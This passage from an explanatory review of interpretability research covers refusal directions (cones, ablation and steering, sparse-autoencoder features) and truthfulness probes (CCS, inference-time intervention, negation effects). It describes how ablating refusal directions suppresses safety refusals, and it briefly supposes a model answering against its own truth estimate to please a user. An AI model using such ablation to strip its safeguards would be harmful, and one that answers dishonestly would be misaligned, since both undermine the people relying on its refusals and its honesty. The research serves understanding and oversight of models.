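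Joad and colleagues then used sparse autoencoders to look for that common component in Gemma and Llama. For each category, they ranked features by how much more often each was active on harmful prompts the model refused than on harmless prompts it answered. In Gemma, they compared each category's top 1,000 features, out of 16,384, at three layers. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 features, whereas two random lists would share about 61. The remaining features were more specialised. Some responded to requests to transcribe audio, for example, and others to demands for exact predictions. Lists of 1,000 probably include many features that barely distinguish the two sets of prompts, so the overlap among the highest-ranked features could be different. But steering with an average of only a category's top ten features raised both kinds of refusal, as the original directions had.

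Combining the same features in different proportions can give different directions. With two features, the mixtures (3, 1) and (1, 3) have a cosine similarity of only 0.6. Joad and colleagues explain their results by suggesting that the categories use a shared core of features in different proportions, and that the specialised features affect how the model words its refusal.

### How one control can have many directions

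Many directions can control refusal even if the model has only one mechanism for it. Suppose a model refuses whenever the two numbers in an activation add up to more than 5, and suppose harmful requests produce (4, 4) and harmless ones (1, 1). Ablating (1, 0) turns (4, 4) into (0, 4), which adds up to 4, so the model complies. Ablating (0, 1) has the same effect. Adding 4 units of either direction to (1, 1) gives a total of 6, so the model refuses. Every direction between these two also causes compliance when ablated and refusal when added. For example, ablating (0.6, 0.8) from (4, 4) leaves (0.64, −0.48), and adding 4 units of it to (1, 1) gives (3.4, 4.2). The model therefore has a two-dimensional refusal cone, even though its decision depends only on the total.

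Steering and ablation can also give different impressions of how similar two directions are. Suppose refusal depends on a direction u, and v has a cosine similarity of 0.5 to u. Steering by 100 units along v moves the activation 50 units along u, so doubling the steering strength makes up the difference. But if an activation lies along u, ablating v removes only 0.5 × 0.5, or a quarter, of its projection onto u, and ablation has no strength setting that could be raised to compensate. This may be one reason why Joad and colleagues' directions looked so similar under steering and so different under ablation.

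The number of directions also depends on what one counts. In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest number of directions that gives reliable control. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and using up to five brought little improvement. Different extraction methods gave different directions that worked about equally well. This is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, because a cone's dimension describes the range of directions that each work alone, not how many must be used together. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) likewise found no useful gain from treating refusal as more than one-dimensional.

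*What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) gives more direct evidence that refusal has a shared mechanism. The study traced how steering vectors for refusal affect later parts of the model and found that vectors obtained in different ways work through similar pathways. About 10% of the connections between the model's components were enough to reproduce the effect.

The common control may not cover every refusal. Wang and colleagues also told their two models to refuse all requests, including harmless ones, and tried to suppress the resulting refusals. Ablating even five directions was ineffective in Llama and damaged the coherence of Qwen's replies. The directions for safety refusals also had little effect, though the comparison is imperfect because the researchers computed those directions from contrasting prompts and the others from contrasting replies. Still, a model told to refuse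 may well be relying on its general ability to follow instructions, which would be hard to remove without other damage.

### Does the model use the directions that work?

A direction can change a model's behaviour through a route that the model does not normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows this with a tiny network that has three internal units. The first unit carries information about the input but does not affect the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, with the same value for every input. The third carries the information that the network uses. The experimenter runs the network on two inputs and copies the component along one direction from one run into the other. When that direction is an equal mixture of the first two units, the output changes just as if the experimenter had copied the third. This happens because copying along the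 mixture uses information from the first unit to change the value of the second. The paper acknowledges that, in such a small network, a rotation of the coordinates can swap the roles of these directions. The example still shows why a change in output is weak evidence about the model's normal computation.

The danger is probably greater for directions found by optimisation. A difference in means reflects a difference in activations that real inputs produce, whereas the search for cones starts from random vectors and optimises them for their effect on the output. It could therefore find routes that the model does not normally use as well as ones that it does.

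A simpler problem is that an effective direction may include parts that do nothing. For small changes, adding αv to an activation changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how sensitive each score is to each number in the activation. If n is a vector for which Jn = 0, then

J(v + n) = Jv + Jn = Jv

so v and v + n have the same effect on the output, although they can point in very different directions. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, use this argument to show that, for small changes, behaviour alone cannot identify a unique steering vector whenever such an n exists.

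The experiments covered formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, but not refusal. Adding a random orthogonal vector of length 1 to a steering vector changed the measured trait by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations on average. Vectors from two different extraction methods also had similar effects, although their cosine similarities ranged from −0.54 to 0.32. The two vectors in the most extreme pair pointed in largely opposite directions but led to the same sentiment score. The simplest explanation may be that neither had much effect. The mathematical argument is stronger than the experiments, and it applies to refusal as much as to any other behaviour.

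### Existence and uniqueness

Arditi and colleagues presented their result only as an existence proof, which the newer studies do not contradict. More than one direction can be necessary and sufficient in the sense that the experiments test, as (1, 0) and (0, 1) each are in the model that adds two numbers. But a reader could easily conclude that there is only one refusal direction, because the paper's title includes the phrase "a single direction" and its text calls that direction "both necessary and sufficient for refusal".

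*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) makes a similar distinction for safety in general. Experiments on a given model can show that its behaviour is very sensitive to changes along some direction, but not that the direction belongs to a unique safety subspace (a set of directions reserved for safety) or that it would survive further training.

The evidence for several directions is also limited. Wollschläger and colleagues tested models of up to 14 billion parameters, Joad and colleagues up to about 9 billion, and Wang and colleagues up to 8 billion, while the original study went up to 72 billion. The Qwen results suggest that larger models may have larger cones, but these studies didn't test this above 14 billion. Wollschläger and colleagues also used the same target replies for every direction in their cone search. They produced those replies by ablating or adding the ordinary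 difference-in-means direction, so the search favoured directions that imitate its effects. They acknowledge that using the same targets may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that refusal directions may exist outside their cones.

Whether the refusal direction is unique matters for separability, because two directions that both control refusal can have different side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1% on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of popular misconceptions, without intervention. Its score fell to 52.8% when its difference-in-means direction was ablated, but only to 56.7% with the direction that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation. The loss was 4.4 points instead of 8.3, so just under half of the original loss depended on which refusal direction the researchers chose.

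## How were truthfulness directions found, and do models use them?

Truthfulness is harder to check than refusal, which anyone can see in a model's reply. This is partly because the word "truthfulness" covers three things: whether a statement is true, which depends on the world; the model's internal estimate of whether it is true, which may be wrong; and honesty, which is whether the model's output agrees with that estimate.

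Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. If the model's estimate favours Sydney and it answers "Sydney", the answer is false but honest. If its estimate favours Canberra but it answers "Sydney", perhaps because the user seems to expect that, the answer is false and dishonest. If its estimate favours Sydney but it answers "Canberra", the answer is true but dishonest.

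Researchers can look up the truth and read a model's output, but they have to infer the model's estimate of what is true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, infers it from whether a model gives consistent answers to related questions. Larger models pass these consistency checks more often, which suggests their estimates are fairly stable, though people still dispute whether to call these estimates beliefs.

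Most studies of truthfulness directions use statements labeled true or false to look for the model's own estimate of whether a statement is true. For easy facts, the labels and the model's estimates nearly always agree, so we cannot tell from a probe's accuracy which one it tracks.

### Reading truth with labels

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) argued that a model needs some internal signal of a statement's truth to predict what comes next, and that a classifier should be able to read that signal. In the paper's example, a model that has just written "The sun orbits the Earth" may go on to call this an old misconception, whereas after "The Earth orbits the sun" it is more likely to discuss the other planets.

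The researchers assembled 6,084 true and false statements on six topics. For five topics, they took facts from reference tables, such as hydrogen's atomic number of 1, and made false versions by substituting a value from another row. For the sixth, ChatGPT supplied scientific facts and their opposites, which two people checked. The researchers ran OPT-6.7B and Llama 2 7B on the statements and recorded the activations at the last word. They then trained a classifier on the activations from five topics and tested it on the remaining one.

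At the best layer, the classifier was right 71% of the time for OPT and 83% for Llama, where guessing would give 50%. In Llama, accuracy ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. Asking OPT directly, with a few labelled examples in the prompt, gave only 54%. The classifier also did more than measure how probable the text was. OPT assigned "The Earth is flat" a probability more than 10,000 times that of "The world is round and rotates", but the classifier scored them 0.03 and 0.62, where 1 means true.

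The results were weaker on 245 statements that OPT had written itself. Accuracy was 56–64%, depending on the layer, and rose to at most 71% after the researchers adjusted the cutoff between "true" and "false". Despite the paper's title, the false ones are not clear cases of lying. A model writes one token at a time, and once it has written "Pluto is the smallest", few endings would make the sentence true. It may then produce a falsehood without having first estimated that the whole sentence would be false.

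The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so its success shows that the activations contain information about truth, but doesn't show that this information lies along a direction. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data to model outputs, still uses the method to answer multiple-choice questions, scoring each option and choosing the one with the highest score.

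### Finding a direction without labels

Training a probe on labels requires someone to know the answers, which may not be possible for the questions that matter most. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without labels by using the fact that "yes" and "no" cannot both be correct answers to a clear question. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction that assigns the two answers opposite truth values.

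It begins by turning each question into a pair of statements, one that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No", and recording the activation for each. The most obvious difference within a pair is the last word, so the researchers subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" versions and the average "No" activation from all the "No" versions. A linear probe then assigns each statement a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make the sum of two losses as small as possible, averaged over all pairs:

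consistency loss = [p₊ − (1 − p₋)]²

confidence loss = [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. On its own, it would allow the probe to give every statement a probability of 0.5. The confidence loss prevents this by pushing the smaller probability towards zero. Some examples:

| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
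| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

To answer a question, the method averages p₊ and 1 − p₋. In the top row both are 0.9, so the answer is "Yes". Swapping the two probabilities in that row would reverse the answer but leave the loss at 0.01, so the loss does not determine which end of the direction means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each test set under both labellings and reported the higher accuracy. Any other property that holds for exactly one statement in each pair would also satisfy the formulas as well as truth does.

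The researchers tested six models on ten datasets but left one model out of the averages because it had already trained on most of the data. For the other five, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, so CCS missed some of the information that the probe could find. Several of the datasets involved classifying reviews as positive or negative, or articles by topic, so the statement being judged true or false was often something like "this review is positive". A direction from one dataset usually worked on the others, which suggests that it did not just reflect the wording of a particular task.

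Burns and colleagues also tried to separate the models' estimates of the right answer from their outputs by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This did not affect most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the researchers could still read the right answer from its activations 83.8% of the time. The unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, rather than the model copying the errors in its prompt, because correctly answered questions at the start of the prompt had a similar effect.

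### Steering towards truthful answers

Neither of these studies altered activations, so they did not show whether the models use the information the probes detected. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using TruthfulQA, the benchmark of popular misconceptions. They worked with attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of each layer. Each head adds its own vector to the residual stream.

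They first joined each of the 817 questions to its true and false answers, which gave 5,918 pairs, and trained a separate linear probe on every head of LLaMA-7B. Many heads were no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3%. They then selected the 48 most accurate heads and computed, for each, the direction θ from the average false answer to the average true one, and the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it. While the model wrote its answer, they added

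ασθ

to the output of each selected head at every token. A typical setting was α = 15, which pushes a head 15 standard deviations along its direction, well beyond its usual range. In terms of the residual stream, the method amounts to adding one fixed vector at each affected layer.

The table gives the percentage of answers that were true and a combined score that also requires answers to be informative, so a model cannot do well by replying "I have no comment" to every question. Alpaca and Vicuna are versions of LLaMA trained further to follow instructions.

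| Model | True answers, before and after | Combined score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6 → 49.1 | 30.5 → 43.5 |
| Alpaca | 32.7 → 66.6 | 32.5 → 65.1 |
| Vicuna | 55.6 → 88.6 | 51.5 → 74.0 |

These gains are large, but putting example questions and answers in LLaMA's prompt gave a combined score of 49.5, higher than the intervention alone. Multiple-choice accuracy rose much less than the scores for written answers, from 27.8% to 31.9% in Alpaca and from 33.3% to 38.9% in Vicuna. Some of Vicuna's gain came from giving fewer informative answers. Its two scores imply that their share fell from about 93% to 84%.

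Li and colleagues point to a gap of 40 percentage points between how often a probe could identify true answers and how often LLaMA wrote them, which they take as a sign that the model represents truths it does not express. If so, the intervention made the model more honest by bringing its answers closer to what it represents as true. But the two rates are hard to compare, because recognising a true answer is easier than writing one and a probe would be right about half the time by guessing. TruthfulQA also scores answers against the facts, not against what the model represents as true, so a model that had only become more sceptical of popular beliefs would score higher too. The intervention brought small gains on three general-knowledge benchmarks, such as a rise from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, which make it less likely that scepticism explains the whole improvement.

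### Simple statements and larger models

TruthfulQA is difficult by design, so a wrong answer may reflect ignorance. Marks and Tegmark instead chose statements so simple that the model would almost certainly judge them correctly. They studied only the truth of plain factual statements, excluding answers to questions, dishonest opinions and falsehoods that a user had asked for. Their datasets covered the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words, and comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four". They paired some datasets with versions whose statements had the opposite meaning, because earlier probes had often failed on sentences containing "not".

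To find where Llama 2 might store a statement's truth, researchers gave the model a prompt claiming that Chicago is in Canada and asked it to label the claim TRUE or FALSE. They then replaced its activations one at a time with those from an otherwise identical prompt about Toronto. Three groups of activations affected the label: those at the city's name, at the end of the statement, and at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. The researchers looked for truth directions at the end of the statement because that is the earliest point at which the model has the whole claim.

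The results depended on the size of the model. In the 7-billion-parameter version, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". In the 13-billion version, true and false statements separated clearly, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" comparisons, so a direction based on one kind would classify the other backwards. In the 70-billion version, both kinds separated in the same direction.

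Directions also transferred between subjects. In the two larger models, probes trained on both kinds of number comparison were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish vocabulary, regardless of the training method. The two subjects have almost nothing in common except that their statements are true or false, so this is strong evidence of a representation that covers both.

Truth probes might be detecting likelihood, because true sentences are usually more probable than false ones. This relation tends to reverse in negated sentences. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country is France, which makes the sentence false. On some datasets where likelihood was a poor guide to truth, probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text did worse than chance. Probes trained on truth generally did well, so they must have detected something besides likelihood. However, the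 experiments could not distinguish truth from what most people believe, because the statements were all uncontroversial.

### Making a model treat false statements as true

Marks and Tegmark then tested whether the model used these directions. They asked it to label statements about Spanish words as TRUE or FALSE. They added a direction to the activations at the end of false statements and subtracted it at the end of true ones. As before, the scores range from 0 for no effect to 1 for a complete reversal.

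| Source of the direction | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| | Trained probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Number comparisons, both kinds | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| | Trained probe | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
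| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| | Trained probe | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |

A direction computed from sentences about cities could almost completely reverse the model's judgements about Spanish words. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) used new software to repeat the strongest result from the 13-billion-parameter model and obtained 0.88 and 0.98, close to the original 0.85 and 0.97.

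In the 13-billion-parameter model, directions with similar accuracy again had different effects, as they did when trained on cities alone. Directions trained on both kinds of number comparison changed the model's labels much less than directions trained on "larger than" alone, even though they classified Spanish statements better. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the methods had more similar effects, and the difference in means had no consistent advantage in making the model label true statements as false.

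The bottom rows of the table are the hardest to explain. The difference in means between likely and unlikely text, which involves no true or false statements, scored 0.70 in the smaller model. The researchers could not fully account for this, but truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the Spanish statements in the test, so a push towards "likely" could have looked like a push towards "true". The evidence that distinguishes truth from likelihood comes mostly from reading the models' activations, and the interventions add little to it.

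### Why the difference in means did well

Marks and Tegmark attribute the gap to the way a trained probe avoids features that overlap with truth, as in the earlier two-dimensional example of truth and topic. They also prove a more general result. If the activations for true and false statements are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, which records how much they vary in each direction, then the best linear classifier points along

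w = Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The trained probe is thus the difference in means with the noisier directions scaled down. If μ₊ − μ₋ = (1, 1), and within each group the first coordinate has variance 1 and the second has variance 4, the probe points along (1, 0.25), because the second coordinate is a less reliable guide to the label. This makes the probe a good classifier, but the average true and false statements still differ by the same amount in both coordinates.

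For steering, the researchers scaled each direction so that adding it to the average false statement's activation would make its own probe give the same score as for the average true statement. In the example, adding (1, 1) to the false average gives exactly the true average. The trained probe's direction scales to (1.18, 0.29), which overshoots the true average in the first coordinate and covers only 29% of the distance in the second, so later layers receive an activation unlike that of a typical true statement.

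The probe's shift is also shorter, 1.21 compared with 1.41, and under this rule it can never be longer than the difference in means. So part of the gap in the table could come from the size of the shift rather than its direction. But Li and colleagues chose the best strength for each direction separately and found the same ranking. LLaMA-7B gave true answers 45.1% of the time with the difference in means, 36.3% with the trained probe's direction and 34.7% with CCS. A random direction gave 32.3%, barely above the 31.6% without intervention, so disturbing the model at random does not explain the larger gains.

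How much the two directions differ depends on the concept and the model. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) found that they nearly coincided for compassion, with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, the averages were 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. Honest and dishonest activations overlapped more in Qwen, so the probe could improve its separation of them more by departing from the difference in means.

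Concepts with widely separated activations don't necessarily steer well either. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found almost no relation between this separation and steering success (R² = 0.002, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation). *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes that success is better predicted by how well the model's output layer can read the concept from an activation. If the layers after an intervention behave roughly linearly, adding a vector changes the output scores by roughly what the output layer reads from that vector. A classifier may find a concept in the activations even when the output layer barely registers it.

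### Do models use these directions?

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason why tracking truth would help a model during training. False statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, two event descriptions from the same article were both false about twice as often as expected by chance. A model that detects one falsehood can therefore better predict what comes next.

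The researchers trained a very small transformer on sequences containing two facts that were either both correct or both random. It memorised the correct facts within about 1,000 training batches. A linear truth signal appeared only after about 7,500 batches, around when the model became less confident in the correct second fact after a false first one. They also tested Llama 3 8B on statements about which language a person speaks. The correct language was about 4.5 times as probable after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding three times the difference in means at one layer tended to raise the correct language's probability, even after false sentences.

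This is good evidence that the model uses something along the direction, at least for one kind of fact. But the use differs from what "truthfulness" suggests, because a model trained this way estimates whether the surrounding text is true and continues it accordingly. Correctly judging the text to be false can therefore make the model more likely to add another falsehood.

The effects are smaller on harder questions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log ratio of the probability of the correct answer to that of a wrong answer of the same type. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, a 5% increase in the ratio. A general direction, from a probe trained on all kinds together, lowered it by 0.07. Steering mostly changed the model's confidence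 and seldom its preferred answer. They suggest that a general probe may combine several narrower signals, and that the model uses only the narrower ones. They report results for one layer and one steering strength, so other settings might have had more effect.

The effect of steering along a direction can also depend on the conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes a direction that made a model answer more factually when the prompt was otherwise empty. After a conversation about chakras, steering along the same direction made the answers less factual. After a conversation about consciousness, the effect was more consistent.

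### How the evidence compares with that for refusal

Refusal and truthfulness studies both start by comparing activations on contrasting inputs, but they test the resulting directions differently. Arditi and colleagues removed or added a refusal direction and observed what the model did. Most work on truth measures how well a direction classifies new statements, and two of the four founding studies did not intervene on the model.

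Truthfulness and refusal directions need different tests because researchers use them for different purposes. A truth probe is most useful when the model's output is misleading, so researchers cannot judge the probe by whether it agrees with the output. If the probe classifies a statement the model has just made as false, the model may be contradicting its own estimate or the probe may be wrong, and researchers cannot tell which from the statement alone. Refusal directions do not have this ambiguity, because refusal is itself the behaviour researchers want to explain.

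There is strong evidence that probes can read truth from a model's activations, but the evidence that truth directions control its behaviour is patchier. Truth probes transfer between unrelated subjects. Intervening on a truth direction almost completely reversed the model's judgements in one narrow labelling task, but the gains on open-ended questions were only partial, and no result in these studies matches the drop in Llama-3 8B's refusals from 95% to 1%. Li and colleagues, and Marks and Tegmark, added or subtracted their directions but did not ablate them in their main experiments, so they did not test whether the model needs the direction to tell true statements from false ones.

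## Do truthfulness directions track truth, and is there only one?

The true statements in a probe's training data usually share properties besides truth. For example, they may be better known or closer to what textbooks contain. A probe that detects one of these other properties can classify the training statements as accurately as a probe that detects truth. The two probes differ only on true statements that lack the property and false statements that have it. Much of the later research on truthfulness directions is therefore a search for such statements.

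### Properties that go along with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list properties that a probe could detect instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and commonly believed, or being accepted by scientists. A probe for any of these would look like a good truth probe on Azaria and Mitchell's statements.

Better training data would rule out some of the alternatives. But researchers need statements with undisputed labels, and if nobody disputes a statement, most people probably believe it and scientists probably accept it. Disputed statements, such as "a $15 minimum wage would raise unemployment," would separate truth from popular belief, but nobody can label them with confidence.

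Negation is easier to test. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers for a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table shows the percentage of statements about scientific facts that the classifiers labeled correctly at three of the model's 60 layers.

| Layer | Ordinary facts | Negated facts, with no negations in training | Negated facts, with negated company statements in training |
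|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

An accuracy of 37% is worse than guessing. The classifiers tended to call true negated statements false and false ones true, as they would if they ignored the word "not". The results in the last column are almost as damaging, because those classifiers had trained on both the ordinary versions of the same facts and 550 negated statements about companies. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the original classifiers had probably found something that merely correlates with truth in affirmative sentences.

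They also object that even an accurate probe may not reveal what a model believes. Suppose someone forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but they are the opposite of what he believes. Training fits a probe to the labels, so the probe can use any information in the activations that predicts them, whether or not the model uses that information as an estimate of truth.

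Some properties that correlate with truth are visible in the text, so researchers can measure how accurate a probe could be using only those properties. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained simple classifiers on Marks and Tegmark's statements without a language model, using only counts of short runs of letters and words. These classifiers did little better than chance on most datasets, but they were 97–99% accurate on number comparisons, where the wording predicts the answer. For example, a sentence that begins "Ninety-three is larger than" is usually true. A probe trained and tested on number comparisons therefore shows very little about the model.

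The text classifier did poorly, however, when tested on a new subject. After Garg trained it on both kinds of number comparison, its accuracy on Spanish vocabulary was 49%, compared with 97% for the best of Marks and Tegmark's probes. This test therefore does not weaken their strongest evidence, which is transfer between subjects. But the text classifier detects only surface wording, so the comparison cannot rule out a property such as "commonly believed", which would also transfer between subjects.

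### Searching without labels

The problem is worse for contrast-consistent search, a method from Burns and colleagues that trains a probe without labels. It requires only that the probe give opposite values to the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy the method perfectly. Let h be 1 for questions that have the property and 0 for the rest. The property could be as trivial as containing an even number of letters. Now take a probe that outputs p₊ = h for the "Yes" version and p₋ = 1 − h for the "No" version. Its losses are

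consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0

so no probe can do better, and its answer to each question is just h. The theorem does not show that a linear probe can compute every such property, or that training would arrive at one of them. It shows that low loss is no evidence of having found truth.

The researchers tested the method in practice on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With ordinary prompts, the method usually succeeded. Then they added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and in many runs the probe perfectly separated the prompts by the added word. Principal component analysis and clustering, two standard methods that look for the largest differences in the data, also separated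 the prompts this way. The activations still contained information about whether the reviews were positive, but the difference between the added words was more prominent.

Real datasets don't contain random inserted words such as "banana", so the researchers also tried a more natural prompt. They told the model that Alice was an expert on film reviews whom everyone agreed with, and added a randomly chosen opinion from Alice to each review. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a version of the model T5 trained to follow instructions, the effect was equally clear only when the prompt repeated the opinion several times. In another experiment, the prompt described Alice's general outlook without stating her opinion on each example, and almost half of the probes still learned to predict what she would say about one category. Tracking what different people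 think can help a model predict the text they write, and their opinions can be as consistent as the model's own estimate of what is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar failure without adding anything to the text. They paired simple sentences with their negations and trained contrast-consistent probes on LLaMA 30B. The loss was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50–57%, and the scoring rule guarantees at least 50%. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one, so it had learned to detect the word "not". Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of each version to prevent this, but Levinstein and Herrmann's probe had a hidden layer and could use differences that remain after the subtraction.

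Training a probe on correct labels solves part of the problem. It does not push the probe to use "Banana" or Alice's random opinions, because they do not help predict the labels. The probe can still rely on other properties that do, such as the absence of negation.

### Negation and a second direction

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure on negated statements without giving up the idea that models represent truth. They propose that an activation contains two truth-related parts. One depends only on whether the statement is true. The other also depends on the statement's polarity, which means whether it is affirmative or negated. In their model, the activation for a statement is

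a = μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G is the general truth direction. The vector t_P is the polarity-sensitive one, and it points from false to true in affirmative statements but from true to false in negated ones. (Neither vector has to have length 1, because their lengths record how strongly the model expresses each part.)

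Suppose an activation has two dimensions, μ is zero, t_G = (1, 0) and t_P = (0, 2). A researcher who trains only on affirmative statements finds a difference in means of (2, 4), which gives the direction (0.45, 0.89). The table shows the scores of four statements on this direction and on the general one, where a positive score means "true".

| Statement | True? | Activation | Score on the affirmative direction | Score on the general direction |
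|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | (1, 2) | 2.24 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | (−1, −2) | −2.24 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | (1, −2) | −1.34 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | No | (−1, 2) | 1.34 | −1 |

The affirmative direction classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones backwards. Adding negated statements to the training data makes the polarity-sensitive parts cancel in the averages, so the difference in means points along (1, 0), which classifies all four statements correctly.

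The relative lengths of the two vectors decide whether a probe trained on affirmative statements fails. Such a probe points along t_G + t_P, while a true negated statement has the activation t_G − t_P, and the dot product of these is

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

When the general part is longer than the polarity-sensitive part, the result is positive and the probe also works on negated statements. When it is shorter, the probe labels true negated statements as false and false ones as true. If the two are equally long, the probe does no better than chance on negated statements.

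Bürger and colleagues estimated the general and polarity-sensitive directions in Llama 3 8B from statements on six topics, each with a negated version. On topics left out of the training data, the general direction classified both affirmative and negated statements accurately. The polarity-sensitive direction classified affirmative statements well but misclassified nearly every negated one. They found the same structure in Gemma 7B and Llama 2 13B. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) reports an especially clear reversal in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A direction estimated from affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, where a general direction reached 0.954.

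The balance between the general and polarity-sensitive parts changes across the model's layers. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B's activations each part explains. At layer 7 of 32, the polarity-sensitive part explained about 38% and the general part about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, the general part dominated and the polarity-sensitive part shrank.

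The probes' behaviour fits the formula. At layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities was almost perfect on new affirmative statements, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. In the middle layers, it transferred well to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a transitional stage in the model's processing and not a general property of how models represent truth. A researcher who studied only the middle layers might never notice the problem with negation, which at layer 8 would make the probe seem to have failed to find truth.

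The choice of model probably matters too. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposes that a probe's success on negated statements depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, and tests this on Llama models from 7 to 70 billion parameters. That would agree with Marks and Tegmark's results on number comparisons, which also depended on model size.

### Is two enough?

Bürger and colleagues counted the dimensions of truth by averaging the activations for true and false statements separately on each topic, then finding the directions along which these averages varied most. One direction explained about 60% of the variation for affirmative statements alone. When negated statements were included, the top two directions together explained just over 60% and roughly matched t_G and t_P. Adding statements joined by "and" or "or" did not produce a third direction of similar importance.

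Much of the variation in the activations lies outside these two directions, and some of it carries information about truth. When the researchers removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. They attribute this to features that track truth only within a single topic. After the removal, a probe trained on affirmative and negated statements no longer transferred to "and" and "or" statements, but one also trained on "and" statements did transfer. So there was some further structure, though it added little to accuracy when the two main directions were present.

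Truth and falsehood may not be opposite ends of one line. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) trained separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. If the two directions were exact opposites, their cosine similarity would be about −1. On average they were less opposed than that, and the probes that generalised best gave the least opposed directions. Some of this gap could be noise, since errors in estimating two directions in a high-dimensional space tend to push their cosine similarity towards zero.

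### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

All these statements are plain assertions of fact. Ying and colleagues asked how far truth directions extend beyond them. They propose that models have truth directions of every degree of generality at once, from ones that work for all kinds of truth to ones that work for only one kind, and call this the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis.

They built datasets for five kinds of truth:

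- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"
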